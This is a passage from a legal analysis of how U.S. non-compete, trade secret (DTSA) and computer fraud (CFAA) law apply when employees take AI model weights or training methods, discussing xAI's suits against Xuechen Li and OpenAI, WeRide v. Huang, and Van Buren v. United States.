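Florida has gone furthest in the other direction. Its CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, allows non-competes of up to four years for workers above a pay threshold, according to Morgan Lewis' *Florida's New CHOICE Act Authorizes Garden Leave* (2025). It also allows garden leave, in which a departing employee stays away from work but is still paid. Judges must grant a preliminary injunction unless the worker has "clear and convincing evidence" that the agreement is invalid or that the employer doesn't need it to stop unfair competition, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Expands Noncompete Enforceability* (2025).

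Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, has moved towards California's approach and will void all non-competes, including existing ones, from 30 June 2027. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the other states with bans. Most states fall in between and enforce restraints that their courts consider reasonable. If a researcher moves from Florida to California, courts in the two states could apply opposite rules to the same contract.

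No federal rule resolves the conflict. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes, but a Texas court blocked it before it took effect. The agency dropped its appeal in September 2025 and formally removed the rule in February 2026. District courts had concluded that the rule exceeded the FTC's authority and was arbitrary (Orrick, 2026). The FTC can still pursue individual employers for unfair non-competes, but state law determines whether a particular clause is enforceable.

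On 1 September 2026, Representatives Scott Peters and Tom Kean reintroduced the Workforce Mobility Act, which would restrict non-competes except in certain cases. A narrower bill that Ro Khanna introduced in October would protect only workers who earn less than $100,000 a year, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026). It would exclude almost every engineer with access to an advanced model.

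### Whether stronger restraints would help

Employers argue that a non-compete protects secrets before anyone misuses them, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards and requires proof that is hard to get. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026) warns that the ban will bring a greater risk of intellectual property theft and higher recruiting and training costs.

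The argument is stronger for AI methods than for most secrets because they lose value quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continues, a year away from the industry would let the rest of the field make up much of the advantage a researcher carried in memory, without the old employer having to prove what the researcher remembered.

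The case for free movement is that it spreads knowledge and lets people start companies. The FTC argued in 2024 that non-competes "suppress new ideas", and EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis thinks they may make it harder to start businesses. The AI industry is decent evidence for this. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. If enforceable two-year non-competes had bound these founders, each company would have started later or not at all.

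One study found that hourly pay rose 2% to 3% after Oregon stopped enforcing non-competes for hourly workers in 2008, but those workers have little in common with AI researchers, so the result is hard to apply to AI. The Washington legislature, however, found that non-competes held down pay and mobility even for high earners, according to Akin Gump's *Washington State Enacts Near-Total Ban on Non-Compete Agreements*.

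Stronger non-competes look like a poor remedy for the danger of a small group controlling a powerful model. They would not stop an engineer who is willing to break a contract and can copy the weights while still employed. They would slow the spread of methods between rivals, which would help the leading company stay ahead. They would also make it harder for staff to resign in protest if an executive began to misuse the model, since those who left could not work in their field for years.

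### What the departing researcher may do

In California, the researcher can start at the rival the day after leaving. The researcher has no files to return and can honestly sign a certificate like xAI's, which covers documents and data, not memories. The old employer owns the ideas the researcher had before leaving, including most of those from evenings and weekends. Later ideas belong to the researcher or the new employer, as long as they aren't based on the old employer's secrets.

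The duty of confidentiality continues, so the researcher may not tell new colleagues the exact data mixture or the learning-rate schedule. It is less clear whether the duty covers general lessons from failed experiments. xAI's definition of confidential information includes "know-how", which, read literally, could bar the researcher from using much of what they learned in three years of work. A California court would probably refuse to enforce the definition that broadly. Taranto cites a 2020 decision in which another federal appeals court applied the policy against overbroad non-competes to an overbroad confidentiality agreement.

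In Florida, a valid non-compete could stop the same researcher from working for the rival for up to four years, and the old employer would not have to show that a particular conversation put a secret at risk. Without a non-compete, the old employer has to find out what the researcher said at the new job, but the employment contract gives it no right to inspect the rival's code, messages or training runs.

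## Civil suits: what the owner must prove and what a court can order

A lawsuit can let a developer see a rival's files, which the employment contract doesn't. To see them under the DTSA, the developer must first describe facts that would amount to misappropriation, the act's term for wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. xAI obtained a court order against its former engineer Xuechen Li five days after suing him. But when it sued OpenAI, which had offered Li a job, the same judge dismissed the case twice.

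### Acquisition, disclosure and use

Section 1839(5) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2022) defines misappropriation as acquiring, disclosing or using someone else's trade secret in certain circumstances. The owner must prove any one of these acts and what the defendant knew at the time.

Acquiring a secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means, such as theft or breaking a duty of secrecy. The engineer in the first test case is therefore liable once the weights reach the private cloud account, even if nobody ever opens the file. It seems a weak defence that the engineer already had lawful access to the weights and so acquired nothing new by copying them. The company gave that access for running the servers, and making a private copy breaks the duty of secrecy that came with it. xAI uses much the same reasoning against Li,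 alleging theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy.

Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is misappropriation if the person learned it by improper means, or learned it honestly but knew or had reason to know of a duty to keep it confidential. The researcher in the second test case learned everything lawfully, so the old employer has no claim about acquisition. It must show that the researcher disclosed or used the training method.

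The rival that hires either of them is liable if, when it uses a secret, it knows or has reason to know that the secret came from someone who stole it or owed a duty of secrecy. Suppose the rival innocently adopts a new hire's suggestion, and a month later the old employer writes to explain where the idea came from. The rival can defend its use of the idea during that month, but it will have trouble defending any use after it reads the letter.

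The rule is less strict for someone who learns a secret by accident, for example from a misdirected email. They are liable only if they had reason to know of the mistake before they materially changed their position, such as by building a product around the information.

The secret must also relate to a product or service used in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for such use. An unreleased model that the developer plans to sell should qualify. A model that the developer plans to keep for internal use is less certain to qualify, though its methods will usually relate to something the company sells.

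### Injunctions and surprise seizures

Section 1836 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lets a judge grant an injunction against "actual or threatened misappropriation". The judge can also order the defendant to take steps that protect the secret, such as handing over a laptop.

Congress put two limits on these injunctions. A judge cannot use one to stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also cannot conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work, such as California's ban on non-competes. The old employer therefore can't use the DTSA to stop the researcher from joining the rival just because the researcher remembers a valuable recipe. But if the employer found a message in which the researcher promised to bring the recipe along, a judge could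 keep the researcher off certain projects for a time.

In exceptional circumstances, a judge can let the defendant keep using the secret in return for a royalty. For example, if thousands of businesses now depend on a model that a rival trained with a stolen method, a judge might think it unfair to those businesses to shut the model down. A royalty is a reasonable remedy when the harm is lost profit, but it doesn't reduce the danger if the taker has removed a powerful model's safeguards.

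An ordinary injunction also depends on the defendant obeying it. For defendants who wouldn't, the DTSA allows a judge to order a seizure without warning them, but only in "extraordinary circumstances". The owner must give specific facts which clearly show, among other things, that:

- the defendant would evade an ordinary order, and would destroy, move or hide the material if warned;
- immediate and irreparable injury will follow without a seizure;
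- the owner is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the defendant took it, or conspired to take it, by improper means; and
- the defendant actually possesses both the secret and the property to be seized.

The owner must also not have publicized the seizure request. Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the owner's staff cannot take part. The court keeps the seized material. Unless both sides agree otherwise, any seized storage device must stay off all networks until a hearing, which normally takes place within seven days. The owner must post security in advance and may have to pay for damage caused by a wrongful or excessive seizure.

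This procedure would suit the engineer's case well if the company knew that the only copy of the weights was on a hard drive in the engineer's flat. It suits a cloud account much less well, because the engineer may not be in "actual possession" of a cloud provider's server, and the judge has to weigh the harm to the provider's other customers. An order telling the provider to freeze the account would be simpler.

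### Damages, fees and the three-year limit

After a trial, the owner can recover its actual loss, plus any gain to the defendant not already counted in that loss. The court can instead set damages at a reasonable royalty, roughly what the defendant would have paid for a licence.

If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award extra damages of up to twice the basic award, bringing the total to as much as three times that award. Lawyers often call this double damages. Suppose a developer loses $60 million in sales and its rival saves another $40 million in research. The basic award is $100 million and the extra damages can reach $200 million, so the defendant could owe $300 million before legal fees.

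An engineer who copies the weights but does nothing with them may owe very little in damages, because the developer has lost no sales and the royalty applies only to unauthorised "disclosure or use", not to acquisition. The injunction is then worth far more to the developer than the damages.

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers. Under the DTSA, the judge can order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, or if the owner brought its claim in bad faith.

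The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A developer may therefore still be able to sue over a careful copy that did not appear in its logs for years. Continuing misappropriation counts as a single claim, so the three years do not restart each time the defendant uses the secret. A developer that finds the copying, decides it is harmless, and waits to see what the employee does with it may run out of time to sue.

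### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train its Grok model. According to xAI, it arranged for others to buy some of Li's shares for more than $4.7 million, which he received on 23 July 2025. He received another $2.2 million on 25 July. xAI alleges that Li copied its files to personal storage that day and deleted his browser history and system logs.

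The timing suggests that Li waited for the money before taking the files, but this is not strong evidence because employees sell shares for many reasons. The two companies also disagree about when Li accepted OpenAI's job offer. xAI says he accepted before he resigned on 28 July. OpenAI said in its answer in its own case that it made the offer on 28 July and that Li accepted by 1 August, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. If OpenAI is right, the alleged copying happened before it made any offer.

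xAI emailed Li a demand for the files on 11 August, the day it noticed the copying, and it alleges that he changed the password of the main storage account that day. Li met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August with a criminal defence lawyer beside him. xAI says he admitted, aloud and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. On 18 August he signed an authorisation for xAI's experts to search his devices and accounts and delete what they found. xAI says it put off suing because of this, then discovered that he had left out the new password. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember it.

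The written admission would be powerful evidence of copying, and probably of wilfulness. But it would not settle the whole case, because an engineer can admit to taking files without admitting that they were trade secrets. Li's lawyers could also argue that he wrote the statement during settlement talks, and federal rules often keep such statements out of a trial.

xAI sued on 28 August, and Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave Li three business days to:

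- give up his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete xAI's information;
- hand over the passwords, and help to recover any he had forgotten; and
- list in writing every place where he had kept or opened xAI's confidential information.

Lin limited the devices and accounts to those that Li had created or used since joining xAI. She also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that it had deleted everything. xAI had sought the order to stop breaches of the employment agreement, so the DTSA's limits may not strictly have applied. The work ban would probably have met those limits anyway, because it was based on evidence that Li had files and would end once he no longer had them.

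Still, parts of the order were very broad. It left xAI to confirm the deletion, which gave the company some control over when Li could work for a competitor. It also barred Li from discussing generative AI with any OpenAI customer, which, read literally, included any friend who paid for ChatGPT.

The order came 39 days after the alleged copying and 22 days after xAI told Li that it knew. This is fast for a court, but copying the files again would take hours at most.

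OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never started there. xAI's suit against him was still pending in June 2026, and he denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### When a prosecutor is interested too

The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car, person and hotel room, according to court filings that Beck Reed Riden describes. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive. The government told Li that he was the subject of a criminal investigation, which means that prosecutors are examining his conduct. It does not mean that they have charged him, and Reuters' June 2026 report mentions no charges.

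The investigation immediately complicated the civil case. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them, even in civil suits. It generally doesn't protect the contents of existing files, but it can protect the act of handing them over, because that amounts to admitting that the files exist and that the person had them. At the hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that Lin would issue an order but warned that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

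Lin's order separated what Li had to reveal from what he had to stop doing. He could invoke the Fifth Amendment against the demands for devices, passwords, lists and sworn answers, but Lin saw no Fifth Amendment problem with banning him from using the files, destroying evidence or working on generative AI at a competitor.

Li then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, including which devices and accounts he had used and who else might have received the data. On 9 September, Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning under oath but could claim the right one question at a time. She also let xAI start collecting evidence from third parties without further delay.

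If a defendant in a civil case refuses to answer a question, the jury, unlike a criminal jury, may infer that the honest answer would have hurt the defendant. But an owner trying to contain a leak needs the answer itself. xAI most needed to know where every copy was, and Li had the strongest grounds for refusing to say, because the answer could also prove a crime. An owner in that position has to rely on its own logs, records from cloud providers and whatever experts can recover from the devices.

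A developer that discovers an employee has taken its weights or ideas has a difficult choice about when to call the FBI. Agents with a warrant can search a home without notice, so they are more likely to recover a hard drive than a developer that asks for it back. But once an employee knows of an investigation, any good lawyer will tell them to stop talking. If the employee took weights, the search is probably worth losing their cooperation. If they took only ideas, agents have less to seize, and the employee's own account may be the best evidence available.

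### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left over the summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. It alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to a personal device. Both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted the files before joining, and that it had never received anything from Li.

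Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Lin therefore assumed that the engineers had taken files, but found that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had not alleged that OpenAI told anyone to steal, or that anyone used the files after starting work there.

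The other departures did not help xAI's case. One person had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after joining OpenAI. Two had kept work chats on their own devices. Two more had taken nothing, as far as xAI alleged.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that "mere possession" of trade secrets isn't enough for misappropriation. Under the statute, acquiring a secret is enough, but OpenAI did not acquire xAI's secrets merely because people it wanted to hire had files at home. Li could be liable for copying xAI's files even if he never used them, and Lin noted that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees.

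Employers are often liable for what employees do as part of their jobs, but this did not help xAI either, because the alleged copying took place before OpenAI employed anyone involved. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early victory over Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. The restraining order was meant to keep Li from using xAI's secrets at OpenAI, and since he never started the job, he could not have used them there.

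xAI asked for six months to investigate before trying again. Lin refused, and said it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint, filed in March, concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, and wanted to learn how xAI had trained Grok 4.

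Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow another. She found that asking candidates about earlier projects is routine in hiring and didn't show that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Reuters reported that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets. Bloomberg Law quotes Lin as reasoning that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

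This seems right as a rule about hiring. Every interview for a senior research job covers past work, and if that were enough for a lawsuit, companies could use trade secret claims as a substitute for the non-competes that California forbids. But the rule also lets a rival learn a good deal from interviews without asking for anything improper. A candidate who explains exactly how their last team fixed a failing training run may have broken a duty of secrecy, but the old employer will rarely find out.

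Job interviews can still lead to an injunction when the evidence is stronger. In April 2026, a federal judge in California granted one in a dispute between two companies that label training data for AI developers. The plaintiff alleged that its competitor had obtained confidential information while interviewing, and eventually hiring, one of the plaintiff's employees. According to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026), the judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying the information.

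xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked for more than $1 million in legal fees on the ground that xAI sued in bad faith (Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026)). Losing twice doesn't prove bad faith. Beck Reed Riden cites a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit reversed a fee award because even a meritless trade secret claim does not justify fees without evidence of an improper motive. OpenAI says the suit was part of a campaign of harassment by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. For its part, xAI can point out that the same judge thought its evidence against Li justified an emergency order.

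In July 2026 Apple also sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees. Apple's case may differ from xAI's on whether OpenAI used the trade secrets, which xAI never convincingly alleged, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* describes the two cases as raising almost identical questions. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if it was using documents they took.

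### Proving use once a model has been trained

A competitor's use of a stolen training method is much harder to detect than its use of a stolen customer list. Customers on the list start getting calls, but a model's finished weights contain no record of the learning rate or the proportions of the training data, and outsiders usually see only the model's answers.

In her Beck Reed Riden article, Sarah Tishler calls this a black box problem. She notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said developers do not fully understand how their models work, and asks how an owner could then show that one stolen file contributed to a particular ability.

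The problem is smaller than this suggests, because an owner can find out how engineers trained a model without understanding its inner workings. The rival's training scripts, settings files, code history and internal messages would show whether its engineers followed the stolen recipe. The owner also doesn't have to prove that the recipe made the model better, since use alone is enough for liability. The recipe's effect on the model matters when the court calculates damages, and Tishler's point is strong there.

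Getting those records is the harder problem. They belong to the rival, and the owner usually can't demand them until its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The complaint has to include facts that make it plausible that the rival used the secret, and many of the best facts are in the records. xAI faced this problem. Courts have not relaxed the standard for AI cases, so an owner has to start with facts it can find without the rival's records.

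The owner can start with its own logs, which can show who copied which files and when, but not what happened to the files afterward. Logs from a cloud provider may show that someone opened or downloaded the files after starting at the rival, which is much closer to proof of use.

When someone copies code carelessly, the bugs copied with it can be evidence of the copying. Tishler cites a 2015 case in which Autodesk alleged that a competitor's software had the same odd behaviour and bugs as Autodesk's. Two teams working independently are unlikely to make the same series of mistakes, even though they may well solve a problem in the same way. This evidence is harder to find in AI because a developer's training code normally stays on its own servers, whereas Autodesk could examine a product on sale.

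Stolen weights are easier to trace than stolen methods if an expert can examine the rival's file. An exact copy will match the original's digital fingerprint. Further training changes the weights and breaks that match, but after light training most weights stay close to their old values, which would be very unlikely in a model trained separately. If the rival uses the stolen model only to produce examples for training a new one, comparing the weights won't work, and the owner must look for records instead.

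Patent applications filed soon after an employee changes jobs can also help if they cover the same subject matter as the stolen secret. So can a product that the rival could not make before. In AI, such a product is weak evidence on its own, because developers often release models with new abilities and most of the improvement is honest.

### Ten weeks in *WeRide v. Huang*

A dispute over self-driving cars shows how an owner can prove use of a trade secret without seeing its rival's code. WeRide alleged that Kun Huang, its director of hardware, had copied confidential information, deleted files from a shared laptop and erased the hard drive of his work MacBook. He then joined a competing business that WeRide said its former chief executive, Jing Wang, had founded. The business operated through two companies, AllRide and Zhong Zhi Xing (ZZX).

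WeRide could not compare the two companies' code before discovery, so it relied on what AllRide had shown in public. Ten weeks after Huang's last day at WeRide, AllRide demonstrated its cars at a recruitment event. WeRide's expert said it would have been "impossible to independently develop" the technology in that time, according to Courthouse News.

Another clue was that AllRide had mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it on the bumper or the rear-view mirror. WeRide's expert testified that its source code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

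Judge Edward Davila found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction in April 2019. According to Jones Day's *Court Grants Rare Preliminary Injunction* (2019), the injunction barred the use or disclosure of WeRide's source code, schematics and other alleged secrets, and WeRide also won faster discovery. Orrick adds that Huang, AllRide and ZZX had four days to return WeRide's materials.

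Fast development is useful evidence of trade secret theft, but it can mislead because a talented team can also work quickly without stolen code. WeRide was itself the fastest company to complete a first test of a self-driving car on public roads, in June 2017, according to the court's opinion in the Caselaw Access Project. That December, the Chinese technology company Baidu sued WeRide and Wang for trade secret theft.

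The argument from speed would be harder to make about an AI model. WeRide's expert could estimate how long a new company needs to make a car drive itself, but an expert on language models would have to allow for published research, openly available models the rival could have built on, and AI tools that write much of the code. The inference would still be strong if a small company with few processors suddenly matched a model that had cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but weak against a large developer like OpenAI, which could plausibly have made the same improvement itself.

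A detail like the position of the radar may be more useful. An AI developer might notice that a rival's model makes the same rare errors as its own, or splits unusual words into the same odd pieces. But the developer would have to rule out innocent causes, such as shared public data or published code.

After the injunction, WeRide accused the defendants of carrying on as before, and Davila issued a wider order. As Renda reported for Courthouse News, WeRide argued that Wang had planned the whole scheme while claiming to have no part in the companies, and that his wife had bought all the shares in the companies' Chinese parent. In April 2020, Davila granted default and sanctions because of corrupted source code, destroyed emails and deleted email accounts (Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions* (2020)). A default means the defendant loses without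 a trial on liability, so WeRide no longer had to prove use, but the records that could have shown how far its code had spread were gone.

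## Computer fraud law and the employee who already has access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) only covers people who enter a computer, or part of one, without permission, and most employees who could take a model have permission. When the Act does apply, it punishes the taking itself. Nobody has to prove that the information was a trade secret or that the taker used it, which might help an owner that cannot prove what a former employee did with its files.

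### The two kinds of forbidden access

Two offences in the CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) fit the theft of a model. Subsection (a)(2) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". Subsection (a)(4) covers anyone who uses the same kind of access to a protected computer to further a fraud and obtain something of value. The term "protected computer" includes every computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which in practice means any computer connected to the internet, whether or not it has security measures.

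For both offences, the person must either access the computer "without authorization" or exceed "authorized access". The Act does not define "authorization", but it defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Judges have argued at length about what "so" means in this definition.

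A first offence under (a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the motive was commercial advantage or private gain, or if the information was worth more than $5,000, as an advanced model's weights certainly would be. A first offence under (a)(4) also carries up to five years.

### The old dispute about disloyal employees

Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether employees who were allowed to open a file broke computer fraud law by opening it for a forbidden reason. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), an employee who had decided to start a competing business erased everything on his work laptop before quitting. The Seventh Circuit held that his disloyalty had ended his authority to use the laptop. By that reasoning, the engineer in the first test case would have lost authorization by deciding to copy the weights for a rival.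 The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits relied instead on the employer's rules, reasoning that an employee who knowingly broke a clear company restriction on using its data exceeded authorized access.

Judge Sandra Ikuta set out the Ninth Circuit's narrower view in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009). Christopher Brekka worked for an addiction treatment centre in Nevada and was negotiating to buy a share of it. He emailed some of its documents, including a financial statement and a report naming patients, to his personal account. The talks failed, he left, and the company sued. Ikuta held that Brekka had authorization because his employer let him use the computer. Only the employer could end that permission, so a change in Brekka's loyalties did not end it. She reasoned that a criminal statute should give people fair warning, and that an employee reading the CFAA would not learn that breaching a duty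 of loyalty was a computer crime.

Brekka's case was fairly easy because he had no written employment agreement, but David Nosal's was harder. After leaving the executive search firm Korn/Ferry, Nosal persuaded former colleagues to download names and contact details from its confidential database for a competing business. They used their own logins, but Korn/Ferry's policy forbade disclosing the information, and the database's opening screen warned that it was for company business only.

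In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), now known as *Nosal I*, Judge Alex Kozinski held that the CFAA covers violations of limits on access but not of limits on use. An employee who may see only product data exceeds authorized access by opening the customer lists, but an employee who may open those lists does not exceed it by sending them to a competitor. Kozinski wrote that if the law covered limits on use, people could become federal criminals by doing sudoku puzzles on a work computer.

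Judge Barry Silverman's dissent dismissed these examples as "far-fetched". Prosecutors had charged Nosal under (a)(4), which requires an intent to defraud, and employees who play sudoku at work have no such intent. Silverman compared Nosal's helpers to a bank teller, who may handle the bank's money but not take it home. Kozinski answered that "exceeds authorized access" has a single definition for the whole Act, so a broad reading would also apply to (a)(2), which requires no fraud. Kozinski's reading of the text seems right. The theft could still be punished under his reading, because prosecutors had separately charged Nosal with stealing trade secrets.

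### *Van Buren v. United States*

The Supreme Court settled most of this dispute in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a law enforcement database, which department policy let him use only for police work. In an FBI sting, he accepted money to look up a woman's licence plate. IPWatchdog (2021) gives the payment as $5,000. The lower courts found him guilty under (a)(2) of the CFAA because he had searched the database for a private purpose.

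The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depended largely on the word "so" in the phrase "entitled so to obtain". The government read the phrase as meaning entitled to obtain the information in those particular circumstances, including any limits in an employer's policy. Ronald Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* explains that Barrett thought "so" had to refer to something already stated in the definition, and the only method stated there is using a computer that the person has permission to access. The question was therefore whether Van Buren could obtain licence plate records through that computer at all, and because he could, his motive did not matter.

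Barrett illustrated the rule with two folders. An employee with access to Folder Y does not violate the Act by taking information from it, even for a prohibited purpose, but does violate it by taking information from Folder X, which is off limits. She called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. The same test applies to outsiders who break into a computer and to employees who enter parts of it that are closed to them.

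Barrett also noted that the government did not argue that a bad purpose makes access to the computer itself unauthorized, and that it could not explain why Congress would forbid opening a file for a bad purpose but not using the computer for one. She added that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break workplace or website rules.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. He focused on the word "entitled", arguing that a person is entitled to do something only when the right conditions are present and that Van Buren's employer had expressly forbidden this search. He drew on property law, under which someone with permission to enter land for one purpose can become a trespasser by entering for another.

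Thomas's view is closer to how most people would describe an engineer who copies a model for a rival, since they wouldn't think that permission to maintain the servers includes permission to take the weights. But (a)(2) doesn't require any harm or dishonesty, so his reading would also cover a lot of trivial behaviour and leave prosecutors to decide which of it to punish.

The majority knew that its narrow reading would reduce protection against insiders. At oral argument, Justice Alito had asked whether it would leave too little protection against insiders such as a bank's own fraud staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the example of an employee who has permission to obtain business records for billing. That employee does not violate the CFAA by obtaining them to sell to a competitor or a foreign government. Trade secret law may still apply,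 and so may the wire fraud statute if the employee used the internet in a scheme to defraud.

### What counts as a closed gate

In footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can limit access under the CFAA, or whether a contract or policy can too. This is puzzling, since the Court had just refused to let a policy decide Van Buren's case. The Congressional Research Service suggests one way to reconcile the two. A rule against playing games at work limits the purpose for which employees use a computer, so breaking it does not violate the CFAA. A rule that nobody may ever open the "games" folder limits the area employees may enter, so breaking it might conceivably violate the CFAA even if the folder has no password. The Research Service adds that much of the opinion suggests otherwise.

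In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a technology-based test, treats the Act as a law against trespass. On that view, judges must separate real barriers from mere "speed bumps". He prefers an authentication test, based on whether the user's own credentials let them through. Footnote 9 of the opinion gives some support to this test by connecting authorization with passing a computer's access gate.

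The most important recent ruling on employees comes from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Pennsylvania, and it favours a technological test of authorisation. The court's amended opinion of October 2025 appears in the appendix to NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025). NRA, a debt collector, had sued two former employees, Nicole Durenleau and Jamie Badaczewski. One day in January 2021, NRA needed to renew a state licence while Durenleau was at home with COVID. She couldn't remember a password, so she gave her work login to Badaczewski, who logged in as her and found the password in a spreadsheet called "My Passwords". The next day Badaczewski logged in again and emailed the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's personal account.

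All this broke several company rules, including a ban on sharing passwords. NRA also argued that its firewall kept Durenleau out while she was at home, so having a colleague log in for her amounted to hacking. Judge Thomas Ambro disagreed because both women were current employees with access to NRA's systems. In his words, "the gates were up", even if company policies prohibited what they did. He held that a current employee's breach of computer-use policies cannot support a CFAA claim without evidence of "code-based hacking".

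NRA objected that the ruling leaves employers with no remedy under the Act, however carefully they write their policies. Ambro answered that employers can still sue for breach of contract or fraud, among other things. He was also plainly unimpressed by the suit, which NRA had filed weeks after both women left and after they had complained of sexual harassment. The Supreme Court declined to hear NRA's appeal on 30 March 2026, as reported in Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). The ruling therefore remains binding in the Third Circuit, but not in California, where the question in footnote 8 is still open.

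### When prosecutors will bring charges

Federal prosecutors also follow a policy that the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* page sets out in its manual. The department adopted it in May 2022, and the page still gave that date for its latest update in May 2026. Before charging someone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must be able to show that:

- code or configuration, and not just a contract or policy, divides the computer into areas such as files, folders or user accounts;
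- the defendant had permission to enter some areas but an unconditional ban on entering others; and
- the defendant entered a forbidden area, knowing the facts that made the access unauthorized.

The policy leaves a narrow exception for written rules that ban someone from a particular file or folder in all circumstances. This exception seems to conflict with the requirement about code, but they can both hold if the folders must exist as separate areas on the computer and a written rule can put one of them off limits. On that reading, the department would go further than Ambro did.

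Prosecutors also won't argue that a contract withdrew someone's access automatically. A developer's employment agreement might say that all access ends the moment an employee accepts a job with a competitor. An employee who accepted such a job on Monday and copied files on Tuesday would have broken the agreement, but the department would not treat the copying as unauthorized access for that reason. An express message revoking access is enough to make later access unauthorized, if the employee receives and understands it.

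Under the policy, prosecutors should decline cases of good-faith security research, which could protect an employee who opens a restricted folder only to test its security. The policy does not bind companies that bring private suits, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. A later administration could replace it without an act of Congress.

### Applying the test to model weights

The engineer in the first test case had permission to read the weights, so under *Van Buren*, copying them to a private cloud account is almost certainly not a CFAA offence. The rival's job offer and the breach of contract do not make that access unauthorized.

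The engineer may arguably have exceeded authorized access if their permission was more limited than that. Many employees need to run a model but don't need to read the file that contains it. Kozinski gave the example of a database that employees can view but not copy, and thought that someone who bypassed the technical restriction to copy it would exceed authorized access. It is unclear whether that view still holds after *Van Buren*, because Barrett gave "so" a different meaning, and a person who may read information can already obtain it. The argument is better for weights than for a customer list, because someone who only sends questions to a model has not obtained its weights. The weights file can therefore still be off limits to that person.

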